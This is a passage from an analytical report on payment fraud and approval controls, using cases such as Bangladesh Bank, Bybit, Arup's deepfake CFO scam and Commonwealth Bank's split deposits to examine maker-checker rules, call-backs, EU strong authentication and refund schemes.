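Bangladesh Bank has been suing RCBC ever since. According to Rappler, a federal court in New York dismissed the first suit in March 2020 because the suit did not make out a racketeering claim. The bank then sued in state court. According to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB's lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*, an appeals court let that case continue in 2024 but threw out the claims of conversion (wrongfully taking another's property) and released four defendants. The New York Fed is not a defendant.

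The case was still open in April 2026, when the New York Supreme Court judge issued a sealing order (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026). An order by the same judge in January lists testimony taken in November and December 2025. The January order keeps RCBC's internal audits secret, partly because RCBC argued that they describe weaknesses in its controls. Outsiders therefore know much less about what happened inside RCBC than about the three people who approved the Revlon payment.

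In September 2025 the head of Bangladesh's Criminal Investigation Department said its inquiry was nearly complete. *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (bdnews24.com, 2025) reports that a Dhaka court had just ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, but that the police had not yet obtained the money. On November 25, 2026, for the hundredth time, the department missed its deadline for submitting the investigation report, and the court gave it until December 30. A Bengali-language report on the postponement (bdnews24.com, 2026) says $66.4 million is still missing. Earlier accounts counted $18 million as recovered, which implies that about $63 million was missing.

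### Bybit, 2025: genuine signers and a false screen

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. In a public notice five days later, the FBI attributed this theft to North Korea too. At Bybit, however, the people who approved the transaction were authorized to do so.

Bybit kept the coins in a wallet that released them only after several authorized people signed, a form of maker-checker. Ben Zhou, the chief executive and one of the signers, said that they believed they were approving a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets and that their screens showed the correct address. The thieves had tampered with the signing software, so the signers actually approved a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

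Bybit's signatures were valid, as the Swift credentials had been, but neither proved that the account holder wanted the transfer. More signers using the same software would have added little protection, as with the reviewers of Citibank's Revlon payment. Citibank's staff, however, misread screens that showed the real entry, while even a careful reader could not have found the fraud on Bybit's screens.

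If the Fed had reached an official in Dhaka by phone and asked whether the bank had ordered the payments, the official would have said no. A similar call would not have exposed the Bybit theft, because the signers would have confirmed that they had approved the transaction. The caller would have had to tell them what the transaction did, and to get that information from somewhere other than the software they had just used.

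Bybit could have used a separate device to work out what the transaction would do from the data the signers were about to sign. It could also have delayed any change in who controlled the wallet, regardless of how the screen described it. Such changes are presumably rare, so a one-day delay would cause little disruption and give staff time to notice an unintended change. Once the coins had left, Bybit had no central operator to ask for a reversal. The FBI could only publish the thieves' addresses and ask exchanges and other firms to block transactions with them.

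## Arup, 2024: impersonated executives and the payment approval chain

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to criminals because he believed the firm's chief financial officer had told him to. He used his own credentials, whereas the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had used stolen ones. "None of our systems were compromised," Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

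In this kind of fraud, known as business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or another trusted person and asks a firm to send money. The criminal usually does this by email, but at Arup a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) convinced the employee.

### The message, the call and the transfers

In mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It called for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, writes that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quotes police superintendent Baron Chan as saying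 that the employee made the transfers because the people on the video call "looked like the real people".

Four to six others appeared on the call, and the employee recognized some of them as finance staff from headquarters, but all were fakes. According to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*, the employee briefly introduced himself and had no other chance to speak. The "CFO" gave his instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the police believe that the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public clips of the executive and sent further instructions by instant message. If the video was prerecorded, nobody on the call could have answered a question from the employee.

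The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging about HK$13 million each. He learned of the fraud when he contacted the head office in Britain, and the police received a report on January 29. Prakash writes that a week passed between the first message and the start of the company's inquiry. The Standard reports that the transfers alone took a week and that the employee called headquarters a week later, which fits better with a first message in mid-January.

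Arup told the South China Morning Post that it could not give details during the police investigation. In these accounts, neither the firm nor the police said how much the employee could send on his own, whether anyone else had to approve the transfers, or whether the bank questioned any of them. RTHK calls him a clerk, while the Hong Kong Government writes that he "gave authorisation" for the transfers, so he may have been the maker, the checker or both. The accounts therefore don't show whether Arup's staff broke a rule, followed a weak one, or were deceived despite following a good one.

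### Why more approvals might not have helped

If Arup did require a second approver in Hong Kong, she would have seen a payment that a colleague had entered under his own name, with the amount and account number he intended. If she had asked what it was for, he would have told her in good faith that the chief financial officer had ordered it in a meeting. A third approver could have asked them both and received the same explanation.

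The fraudsters may also have prepared the other approvers. Chan said the false CFO had contacted other staff in Hong Kong by WhatsApp, e-mail and one-to-one video call. Any approver contacted this way would have had a seemingly independent reason to believe the employee.

This is a common-cause error, but the remedies for Citibank's Revlon payment would not have prevented it. At Arup, a clear statement of the amount leaving the firm would have matched what everyone expected. A second person entering the payment separately would have entered the same figures, and the right employee would have received and passed a step-up authentication request. The payment details were correct, and only the reason for the payment was false. To check the reason, an approver has to ask someone who did not get it from the fraudsters. The same would apply to a person who approves an AI agent's payments and knows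 only what the agent reports about who requested them.

The employee tried, in a way, to resolve his doubts by joining the call. But the invitation came in the suspicious message, so the sender controlled both the claim and its apparent confirmation.

### Nine companies that lost money to false e-mails

Arup's approval rules are not public, but an earlier American investigation gives some idea of how such rules fail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined whether nine public companies had broken securities law by having insufficient internal accounting controls. All nine had wired money to fraudsters who posed by e-mail as executives or suppliers. The SEC took no enforcement action, but warned in its October 2018 report that other companies might face it (SEC, 2018).

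The nine companies lost nearly $100 million in total, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018). Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues write in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* that the companies recovered little of the money and that individual losses ranged from $1 million to over $45 million. The largest loss was therefore almost half the total.

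Some of the companies had rules that could have stopped the payments. At one, staff did not follow the requirement that two people authorize a wire. At another, an employee misread the table of who could approve what. Mondaq's *SEC report warns of potential internal controls enforcement actions* adds that two of the employees who disregarded or misinterpreted procedures were executives. White & Case's *Stop payment SEC investigative report highlights need proper training* says that in many cases employees did not question even requests that were "clearly outside of the employee's domain".

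Software that enforces maker-checker can prevent the first two failures, because staff no longer have to remember the rule or interpret the table. But it can't make the second person ask why the company is paying. The SEC's cases don't show how often asking would have helped, because all nine companies were victims and the investigation didn't include companies whose staff received similar e-mails and did not pay.

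### What the fraud figures count

The broadest regular figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals for business email compromise, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
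| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by about 15% over the two years, but losses rose by only 3%. That could mean the typical fraud has become smaller, or that more victims of small frauds now report them. The totals depend on who chooses to complain and what they say they lost, and a firm that fears embarrassment may not report at all. The FBI cautions that its ransomware figures leave out cases that victims reported directly to its field offices, and these totals presumably have the same gap. They also exclude false requests that a clerk or a control stopped, so they cannot be used to measure how well any control works.

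Losses to deepfakes are harder to measure. In 2025 the FBI counted 135 complaints of business email compromise that involved AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of all losses from this type of fraud. The count includes emails written with chatbots as well as cloned voices. These figures are probably too low, because analysts applied the AI label only when the victim mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Victims who don't realize that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI. The $893 million in the headline covers all crime with an AI label, including $632 million of investment fraud.

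With so few complaints, one large case can account for most of a year's reported losses. Arup's loss equals about 85% of the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise.

Claims that deepfake fraud is growing rapidly need similar care. The legislator who questioned the Hong Kong government in June 2024 cited an unnamed study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. The police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023, and Arup's accounted for about 98% of the money. The other two were a series of loan applications with swapped faces, worth HK$200,000, and a fake video conference in May 2024 that cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. Growth rates like the one cited often come from companies that sell identity checks and count the suspicious attempts they flag, whether or not anyone lost money.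 Both figures could be accurate, but only the police figure reflects losses that victims reported.

### Call-backs

A call-back exposes the fraud if it reaches the person the fraudster is impersonating. Arup's employee could have looked up the chief financial officer in the staff directory, rung him and asked whether he had ordered the transfers, which the real officer knew nothing about. The caller doesn't need to judge whether a face or voice is genuine, so the method should keep working as deepfakes improve.

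Other checks depend on spotting the fake. The Hong Kong police suggest asking people on a video call to turn their heads, or testing them with questions. These checks would probably have exposed a recording, but live deepfakes already existed. Greig made one of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though he did not find it very convincing. At the time of the Arup case, an expert told The Standard that automated detection tools under development were over 70% accurate. If such a tool wrongly flagged 30% of genuine calls, a firm with 100 video calls a day would get about 30 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them.

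The evidence for call-backs is mostly cases and expert advice. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) recommends calls to pre-verified numbers. Arup's case supports the practice, since contact with headquarters exposed the fraud, though only after the money had gone. In a Hong Kong case from 2026, a caller with a falsified caller ID posed as an overseas chief executive and got an employee to send HK$14.5 million. The fraud came to light when the bank asked the parent company about the payment, according to The Standard's *Police arrest 61 in citywide crackdown as phone scams surge*.

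It mattered whom that bank chose to ask. Banks often confirm a large payment with the customer's authorized contact, who may be the employee who sent it. At Arup, that employee would have confirmed the payment. A firm can reduce this risk by giving its bank a contact outside the office that enters payments. It can also assign its own call-backs to someone who has not heard the story behind the request.

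Urgency and rank make staff less likely to call to verify a payment. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan, quoted in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally do not interrupt them, and leave quickly so that victims don't ask for clarification. The demand for secrecy also discourages calls, because a clerk may fear that checking a confidential deal would breach confidentiality. If the firm requires a call for every payment above a certain amount, the clerk can say he is following the rule, and the call no longer implies that he doubts his boss.

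### Payee-name checks and delays

In a payee-name check, the sender's bank compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they don't match. It works best when the fraudster claims to be a known supplier but gives someone else's account number. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received an e-mail that seemed to come from a title company, which handles property sales, and sent more than $1.3 million to the account listed in it. According to the FBI, the account belonged to a victim of another scam, so a name check would probably have shown a mismatch.

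Checking the payee's name against the account holder's is much weaker protection against a false executive, who can invent a reason to pay anyone. If the "CFO" had given the true names of the five account holders and described them as parties to a secret deal, every name would have matched. The account holders' names are not public, so we can't know what a check would have shown at Arup. A mismatch also usually produces a warning that the employee can override, and an employee under orders from the top may do so.

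A delay for new payees holds the first payment to an unfamiliar account for a set period. At Arup, a one-day hold would have helped only if someone who had not been deceived had checked the payment during that time, because the employee took at least several days to discover the fraud. The firm could instead limit how much it sends to a new payee. With a cumulative limit of HK$10 million for each new account in its first two weeks, the five accounts could have received at most HK$50 million, a quarter of what Arup lost. A thief could avoid this limit by opening more accounts, so the firm would also need a limit on total payments to new payees.

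Some evidence suggests that a little extra time can be valuable. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases involving various types of fraud. The banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58%. Victims had reported these cases and the FBI had chosen to pursue them, so the rate for all frauds is probably lower. In one case, a city government office in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account as the Missouri buyer. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire. Large firms have more reason than individuals to stop a payment early, since rules on reimbursing fraud victims mainly protect consumers.

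### No exceptions for senior staff

Under a ban on exceptions, nobody can use rank to waive a check, not even the chief executive. The ban protects junior staff from someone impersonating an executive, because even a real executive could not skip the call-back. It also applies when the person deceived is senior. The chief executive of a Singapore-based firm transferred a reported $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after fraudsters posed as the chairman on WhatsApp, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). The SEC's cases also suggest that executives need such a rule as much as clerks do. None of these cases shows how much a ban reduces losses.

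A ban fails if staff treat it as a formality. An employee who believes that the chief financial officer is waiting may ask a colleague to approve the payment without looking, and the record will still show two approvals. The ban must also allow for genuine secrets, because companies sometimes have to pay quickly for confidential acquisitions. A firm can name a few people in advance, such as its general counsel and head of treasury, who must know about every confidential payment. The clerk can then call one of them on a known number without breaching the secrecy of the deal, and must stop the payment if that person has never heard of the transaction.

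## Extra authentication for riskier payments in Europe

Firms like Arup mostly decide for themselves which payments need a further check, but the law specifies this for customers' electronic payments in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Since 2020, banks and other payment providers there have had to use strong customer authentication, a legally defined form of step-up authentication, unless a payment qualifies for an exemption. One exemption is open only to providers with little fraud, so the line between routine and risky payments depends on each provider's fraud record. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish annual figures on both fraudulent and ordinary payments in the area.

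### Two proofs of identity and one code

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as her fingerprint). Together, the proofs generate a code that the provider accepts only once. The provider must block further attempts after at most five consecutive failures. It must not reveal which proof was wrong, so a thief cannot work them out one at a time.

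A second proof adds little security if a thief can get both in the same way. The regulation therefore requires providers to ensure that a breach of one does not compromise the other. This is difficult when the same phone runs the banking app and receives the code, since malware might capture both proofs. Providers have to take precautions, such as running the sensitive software in a separate secure part of the phone.

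For online payments, "dynamic linking" means that the provider generates a code valid for only one amount and one payee. The provider shows the customer both and rejects the code if either changes. Suppose a customer approves €400 for her plumber, and malware on her laptop then replaces the plumber's account with a thief's. Her code is valid only for the plumber, so the payment to the thief fails. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees.

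Providers must also protect the payment details shown to the customer from tampering. Otherwise she could see the plumber's name on the screen while approving a payment to the thief. Thieves deceived Bybit's signers in roughly this way.

Dynamic linking does not protect a customer who, like Arup's employee, has been tricked into paying a thief. If a caller persuades her that her savings are in danger and that she must move them to a "safe account", she sees the amount and payee she expects and generates a valid code.

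### Exemptions and their limits

Demanding two proofs for every cup of coffee would be slow, so providers may skip strong authentication for some payments. These are the main exemptions:

| Exemption | Largest single payment | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | No more than €150 in total, or five payments, since the last strong authentication |
| Low-value online payment | €30 | No more than €100 in total, or five payments, since the last strong authentication |
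| Transaction risk analysis | €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Real-time checks find nothing suspicious |
| Trusted payee | No limit | The customer used strong authentication to put the payee on her list |
| Recurring payment | No limit | Same amount and payee each time, with strong authentication at the start |

Providers may also exempt payments at parking and transport machines, transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same provider, and payments made through companies' dedicated systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure.

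The low-value exemption has both a transaction limit and a cumulative limit, because a thief could otherwise split a large sum into small payments, as depositors at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia split deposits to stay below a threshold. A thief making €30 payments with one customer's card details would have to pass strong authentication before taking €200. But the cumulative limit applies to each customer separately, so a thief with 10,000 stolen card numbers could take €30 from each, €300,000 in total, without reaching it. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) suggests that fraudsters do test large volumes of card numbers where strong authentication may not apply.

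The trusted-payee exemption has a different weakness, because one authentication allows any number of later payments. Credit transfers to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers as a whole. Thieves can also exploit a single approval through digital-wallet provisioning fraud, in which a thief typically gets the victim to approve adding her card to a wallet on the thief's phone, and then shops with it. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, which summarizes a study by the European Payments Council, lists this fraud among current threats.

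### How a provider loses an exemption band

Under transaction risk analysis, the provider scores each payment as it happens. It looks at the customer's past spending and location, for example, and at signs of malware or a known fraud pattern. A low score is not enough, because the provider's own fraud rate must also be at or below a reference rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) gives these rates:

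| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Reference rate for online card payments | Reference rate for online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a bank's customers make €2 billion of online card payments in a quarter, of which €1.1 million is fraudulent, giving a fraud rate of 0.055%. According to an EBA answer to a question about the rule, a provider needs a rate of 0.06% or less to exempt card payments of up to €250. This bank qualifies, so a customer can buy a €180 coat without a code if the purchase looks normal.

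If fraud rises to €1.4 million on the same volume, the rate becomes 0.07%, which is too high for the €250 band but low enough for the €100 band. If the rate stays there, the bank has to ask for strong authentication on the coat. The cut-off for the €250 band at this volume is €1.2 million, only €100,000 above the bank's original fraud total. The bank has a commercial reason to stay below the cut-off, because some customers presumably abandon a purchase when they have to find their phone.

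Better Regulation's *Article 19 Calculation of fraud rates* bases the rate on the value of payments, both authenticated and exempted. A provider can therefore keep a band even if fraud on its exempted payments is high. Suppose the bank exempted €400 million of its €2 billion in payments, with €600,000 of fraud in the exempted payments and €500,000 in the rest. The exempted payments would have a fraud rate of 0.15%, above every reference rate in the table, but the overall rate would be 0.055%.

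Because providers report the figures that determine their own limits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires a yearly audit of the method, the model and the reported fraud rates. An outside auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. The regulation also requires providers to record their fraud data at least quarterly.

The average fraud rate on online card payments in 2024 was 0.091%, which would qualify a provider only for the €100 band. The comparison is rough because the average includes some payments that providers leave out of their own calculation. Online credit transfers averaged 0.001%, low enough for the €500 band, but providers rarely used transaction risk analysis for them. The EBA and ECB think this may reflect caution.

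### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Payment fraud in the EEA rose 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, about €2 of every €100,000 paid. Measured by value, providers applied strong authentication to 77% of electronic credit transfers and 64% of card payments. Measured by number, they applied it to only 40% of card payments, largely because of contactless payments in shops.

Within the EEA, card payments made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it, by both value and number. When the recipient's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. But for credit transfers, the fraud rate by value was higher on authenticated transfers than on exempted ones.

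Authenticated transfers can have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones even when authentication reduces fraud, because providers authenticate the transfers that most attract thieves and exempt those that are hard to exploit. Suppose strong authentication halves fraud on risky transfers, from 0.004% of their value to 0.002%. Companies' dedicated payment systems, the most common reason for exempting an online transfer, have a fraud rate of about 0.0001%. The authenticated transfers would still have twenty times the fraud rate of transfers made through those systems.

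The card figures should be read with the same caution, although they point in the expected direction. Providers are supposed to exempt payments that look safe, which would make authentication seem less useful than it is. But payments without strong authentication also include charges that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as subscriptions, and including these makes authentication look more useful. For online card payments in the second half of 2024, they had a fraud rate of 0.12%, against 0.08% for payments exempted by transaction risk analysis.

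The 0.08% fraud rate for payments exempted through transaction risk analysis is slightly below the 0.091% average for online card payments. The EBA and ECB compare exempted online card payments with the 0.033% average for all card payments, most of which are purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. They note that the exempted payments generally had more fraud than this average, and suggest that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions.

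As a share of payment value, card fraud was also 17 times as high when the recipient's provider was outside the EEA as when the payment was domestic. The EBA and ECB attribute this partly to missing authentication. But even authenticated card payments to recipients outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates than card payments within it, so something else must contribute. The two institutions raise the possibility that providers in different countries do not cooperate well enough against fraud.

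The EBA (2025) said in its press release on the report that the requirement had helped reduce fraud. This is plausible for cards, since a stolen card number alone is no longer enough for many online purchases. But the figures begin in 2022, two years after the requirement took effect, so they cannot show whether fraud fell from its earlier level. A stronger test would compare payments just below the €30 limit with payments just above it, which should be alike in most other ways. This test would still be imperfect, because thieves who know the limit will choose amounts below it.

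### Fraud that customers authorize themselves

Fraudsters who cannot get past strong authentication can persuade the customer to complete it for them. This kind of manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24% between those years, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation therefore rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. These totals are consistent with criminals switching methods, but also with new criminals taking up manipulation.

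Newer figures suggest the shift has continued. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), the value of fraudulent transfers in the euro area rose by around 15% in the second half of 2025 from a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly. In Belgium, transfers made up about 22% of fraud cases in 2025 but more than 83% of the money, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026).

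In 2024 customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers but only 38% on cards. Liability rules may help explain the gap. A provider that skips strong authentication under an exemption takes on liability for unauthorized payments. If the customer did authenticate, the provider can argue that she authorized the payment, and the EBA and ECB suspect that many providers treat every authenticated payment as authorized. The extra check can then move the loss from the bank to the customer, even when a fraudster talked her through it. A bank that can pass on the loss has less reason to question a strange transfer. The New York Fed may have had similarly little reason to question Bangladesh Bank's orders.

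### Refunds in the United Kingdom

Britain calls this authorized push payment fraud, because the victim "pushes" the money to the fraudster. Since October 7, 2024, providers have had to reimburse eligible victims, and the sending and receiving providers share the cost. The requirement replaced a voluntary code, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains. Charging the receiving provider is meant to make it more careful about whose accounts it opens, since the fraudster needs an account to receive the money.

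Victims normally get their money back within five business days, according to Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded*. They can lose the right to a refund if they were grossly negligent, according to The Independent. The rule covers transfers within Britain's Faster Payments system by individuals, and by small businesses and charities with an annual income below £1 million, so a company like Arup would get nothing. Providers may deduct £100 from a claim and need not pay more than £85,000. The regulator first proposed a maximum of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

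The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which made the rule, reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 31, 2026. Of these, 301,500 were in scope, and providers returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in those 301,500 claims. That is an average of about £1,050 per in-scope claim, so the £85,000 maximum probably affects few victims.

Before the rule, refunds depended heavily on the victim's bank. Providers returned 60% of losses by value between January and October 7, 2024, according to Payment Expert's *PSR data shows uneven APP fraud outcomes before reimbursement mandate* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the later 88%, which excludes almost a third of claims because they fall outside the rule, such as disputes over whether a seller delivered what he promised. A review by the consultancy Frontier Economics counted all claims and estimated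 a smaller gain, from 54% to 65%, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

The same review estimated that the policy had reduced fraud losses by £73 million a year, with the biggest improvements at the firms that had suffered the most fraud. If that is right, making banks refund victims also prompted them to prevent fraud. UK Finance, which represents the banks, disputes this account, and its own data show this kind of fraud rising by 19% in 2025.

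The disagreement arises partly because the two sides date frauds differently. Frontier Economics used the date of the victim's payment, while UK Finance uses the date the provider closes the claim. A woman who sends money to a supposed fiancé in March may not realize until the following year that he does not exist. A count by payment date will miss her case if the researchers collect their data too early, and UK Finance says that romance and investment scams are increasing significantly. A count by closing date includes her case but assigns it to a later year, when banks' controls may have been different. Both sides have a stake in the result, since the regulator was reporting on its own policy and UK Finance's members pay for the refunds.

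Refunds might also make customers careless. The regulator says it has seen no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, and notes that providers rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The 3% figure is weak evidence because it leaves out customers who ignored a warning and were refunded anyway. A better measure would compare how often customers went ahead with a payment despite a warning before October 2024 and afterward.

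### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to adopt a narrower right to a refund. Its member governments, meeting as the Council, approved the text of a new Payment Services Regulation in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament has since backed it by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on December 14. If the EU publishes the regulation in early 2027, the main refund rules will apply from around the end of 2028.

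A provider will have to refund a consumer in full if a fraudster tricked her by posing as that provider, as Hameed did to the customers of Lloyds. She must report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police. The provider can refuse if it proves that she was grossly negligent, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The new right is for consumers only, and Hameed's victims were businesses. It also excludes investment scams, romance scams and fraud by people posing as police officers. Some of those victims may still be compensated, because a provider without adequate anti-fraud measures will have to cover the resulting losses, according to TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules*.

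The regulation will also extend payee-name checks to all credit transfers, about six months after the refund rules apply. If the recipient's provider fails to carry out the check and a payment goes wrong as a result, it must compensate the payer's provider. Online platforms that ignore reports of fraudulent content may have to repay providers for the resulting refunds. Telephone companies will have to help combat faked caller IDs but will not owe compensation under the regulation.

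## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: deposits split to stay below a threshold

Between December 2014 and August 2015, a money-laundering syndicate made 2,525 cash deposits, totalling about A$20.6 million, into accounts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. All but 63 were under A$10,000, the amount at which an Australian bank must report a cash transaction to the government. These figures come from the *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) filed against the bank by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. The bank's machines accepted up to A$20,000 at a time, so the syndicate could have made far fewer deposits if it had not been trying to avoid these reports. A fixed threshold encourages this kind of splitting when the amount is widely known.

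### Reports, daily totals and the crime of structuring

In the United States, banks must send the government a currency transaction report for cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer who deposits $15,000 still gets the money in her account. Most honest customers have no reason to mind the report, but a launderer does, because it ties the cash to a name and an account.

To counter splitting, American law requires a bank to add up the cash deposits it knows were made by or for the same person on one business day, and to report them if they total more than $10,000. The bank must therefore report four $3,000 deposits made in one afternoon, but this rule does not require it to report $9,000 deposited every weekday, which adds up to $45,000 a week.

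A separate criminal offence, structuring, covers the slower pattern. It is a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The offence has no time window, so it still applies when the deposits are made on different days, but prosecutors must prove intent. Australia has a similar offence. Two members of the syndicate faced that charge, along with charges of dealing in the proceeds of crime, and received prison sentences of more than five years and more than six years.

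The American threshold dates from 1970, and the government has never adjusted it for inflation, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025). U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a House bill, would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. A committee sent the bill to the full House with a report dated March 19, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1799 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act* proposes the same figure. The House bill's sponsor estimates that it would cut the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60 to 80% (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026).

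The Treasury may act before Congress does. In July 2026 Andrea Gacki, the head of its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, faced pressure from lawmakers of both parties and said senior officials might raise the threshold, although a related rule proposal had left this out (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving to relax the reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

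That same month, the Treasury renewed a much lower threshold for some businesses. Until March 1, 2027, check cashers, currency exchanges and similar firms in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026) adds that the Treasury is encouraging these firms to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000. Officials evidently expect some customers to adjust to the lower threshold. Launderers would also adjust to a higher one. If it were $30,000, a launderer who now makes three unreported deposits of $9,000 could make a single unreported deposit of $27,000.

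### The deposit machines

The bank installed its first five "intelligent deposit machines" in May 2012. The machines counted cash and credited it immediately to the chosen account, and the account holder could then send it abroad at once. The depositor could remain anonymous. AUSTRAC attributes the A$20,000 cap on each deposit to the machine's capacity of 200 notes. The bank set no daily limit, so a depositor could make repeated deposits on the same day.

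The bank later agreed a statement of facts with AUSTRAC and attached it to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). It shows that the deposit machines took in A$868,825 in their first month and about A$1.7 billion in May 2017, when there were 805 of them. Average monthly deposits per machine rose from about A$174,000 to A$2.1 million. The bank's procedures required a money-laundering risk assessment before launch. Staff had done one for ordinary cash machines but did not notice that nobody had done one for the deposit machines.

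The bank used a program that identified large cash deposits at the machines by two transaction codes and filed the threshold reports automatically. In November 2012, to deal with an error message in online banking, the bank gave certain deposits a third code, but nobody added it to the program's search. Over almost three years, the bank failed to send 53,506 reports on time, covering A$624.7 million. These were about 95% of the threshold reports due from the machines but only 2.3% of all the bank's threshold reports, which may be why the gap went unnoticed. It was discovered in August 2015, when AUSTRAC could not find reports for two deposits that the bank had mentioned in a separate report of suspicious activity.

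The missing reports mattered because some launderers did not split their deposits. In its claim, AUSTRAC counted A$44.8 million in machine deposits to accounts involved in money-laundering prosecutions. About A$17.9 million of this, or 40%, came in deposits of A$10,000 or more.

By April 14, 2015, the bank had identified the splitting in 16 of the syndicate's accounts and reported it to AUSTRAC. According to the claim, the syndicate then put another A$9.24 million into 15 of those accounts by the end of June. In December 2015 AUSTRAC warned banks that anonymous deposits without daily limits were a "significant vulnerability". The following July, the bank rated the machines' remaining risk as low, reasoning that its monitoring was producing reports of suspicious transactions. But a report is a detective control, and the cash could be in Hong Kong before an analyst opened the alert. A blank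 data field had also kept the monitoring from working as intended on 778,370 accounts for up to three years.

AUSTRAC sued in August 2017, and the bank began imposing daily limits that November. In June 2018 a judge approved an agreed penalty of A$700 million, about 7% of the bank's annual profit. Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) attributes A$180 million of it to the missing risk assessments and controls on the machines and A$125 million to the late threshold reports. The rest was for failing to monitor accounts, report suspicions and check customers. By AUSTRAC's count, the bank had earned A$11,066 in fees on the syndicate's transfers abroad. The judge found that the bank had not broken the law deliberately. AUSTRAC dropped the allegations that the bank still denied, so the court did not test every figure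 in the claim.

### What a cumulative limit adds

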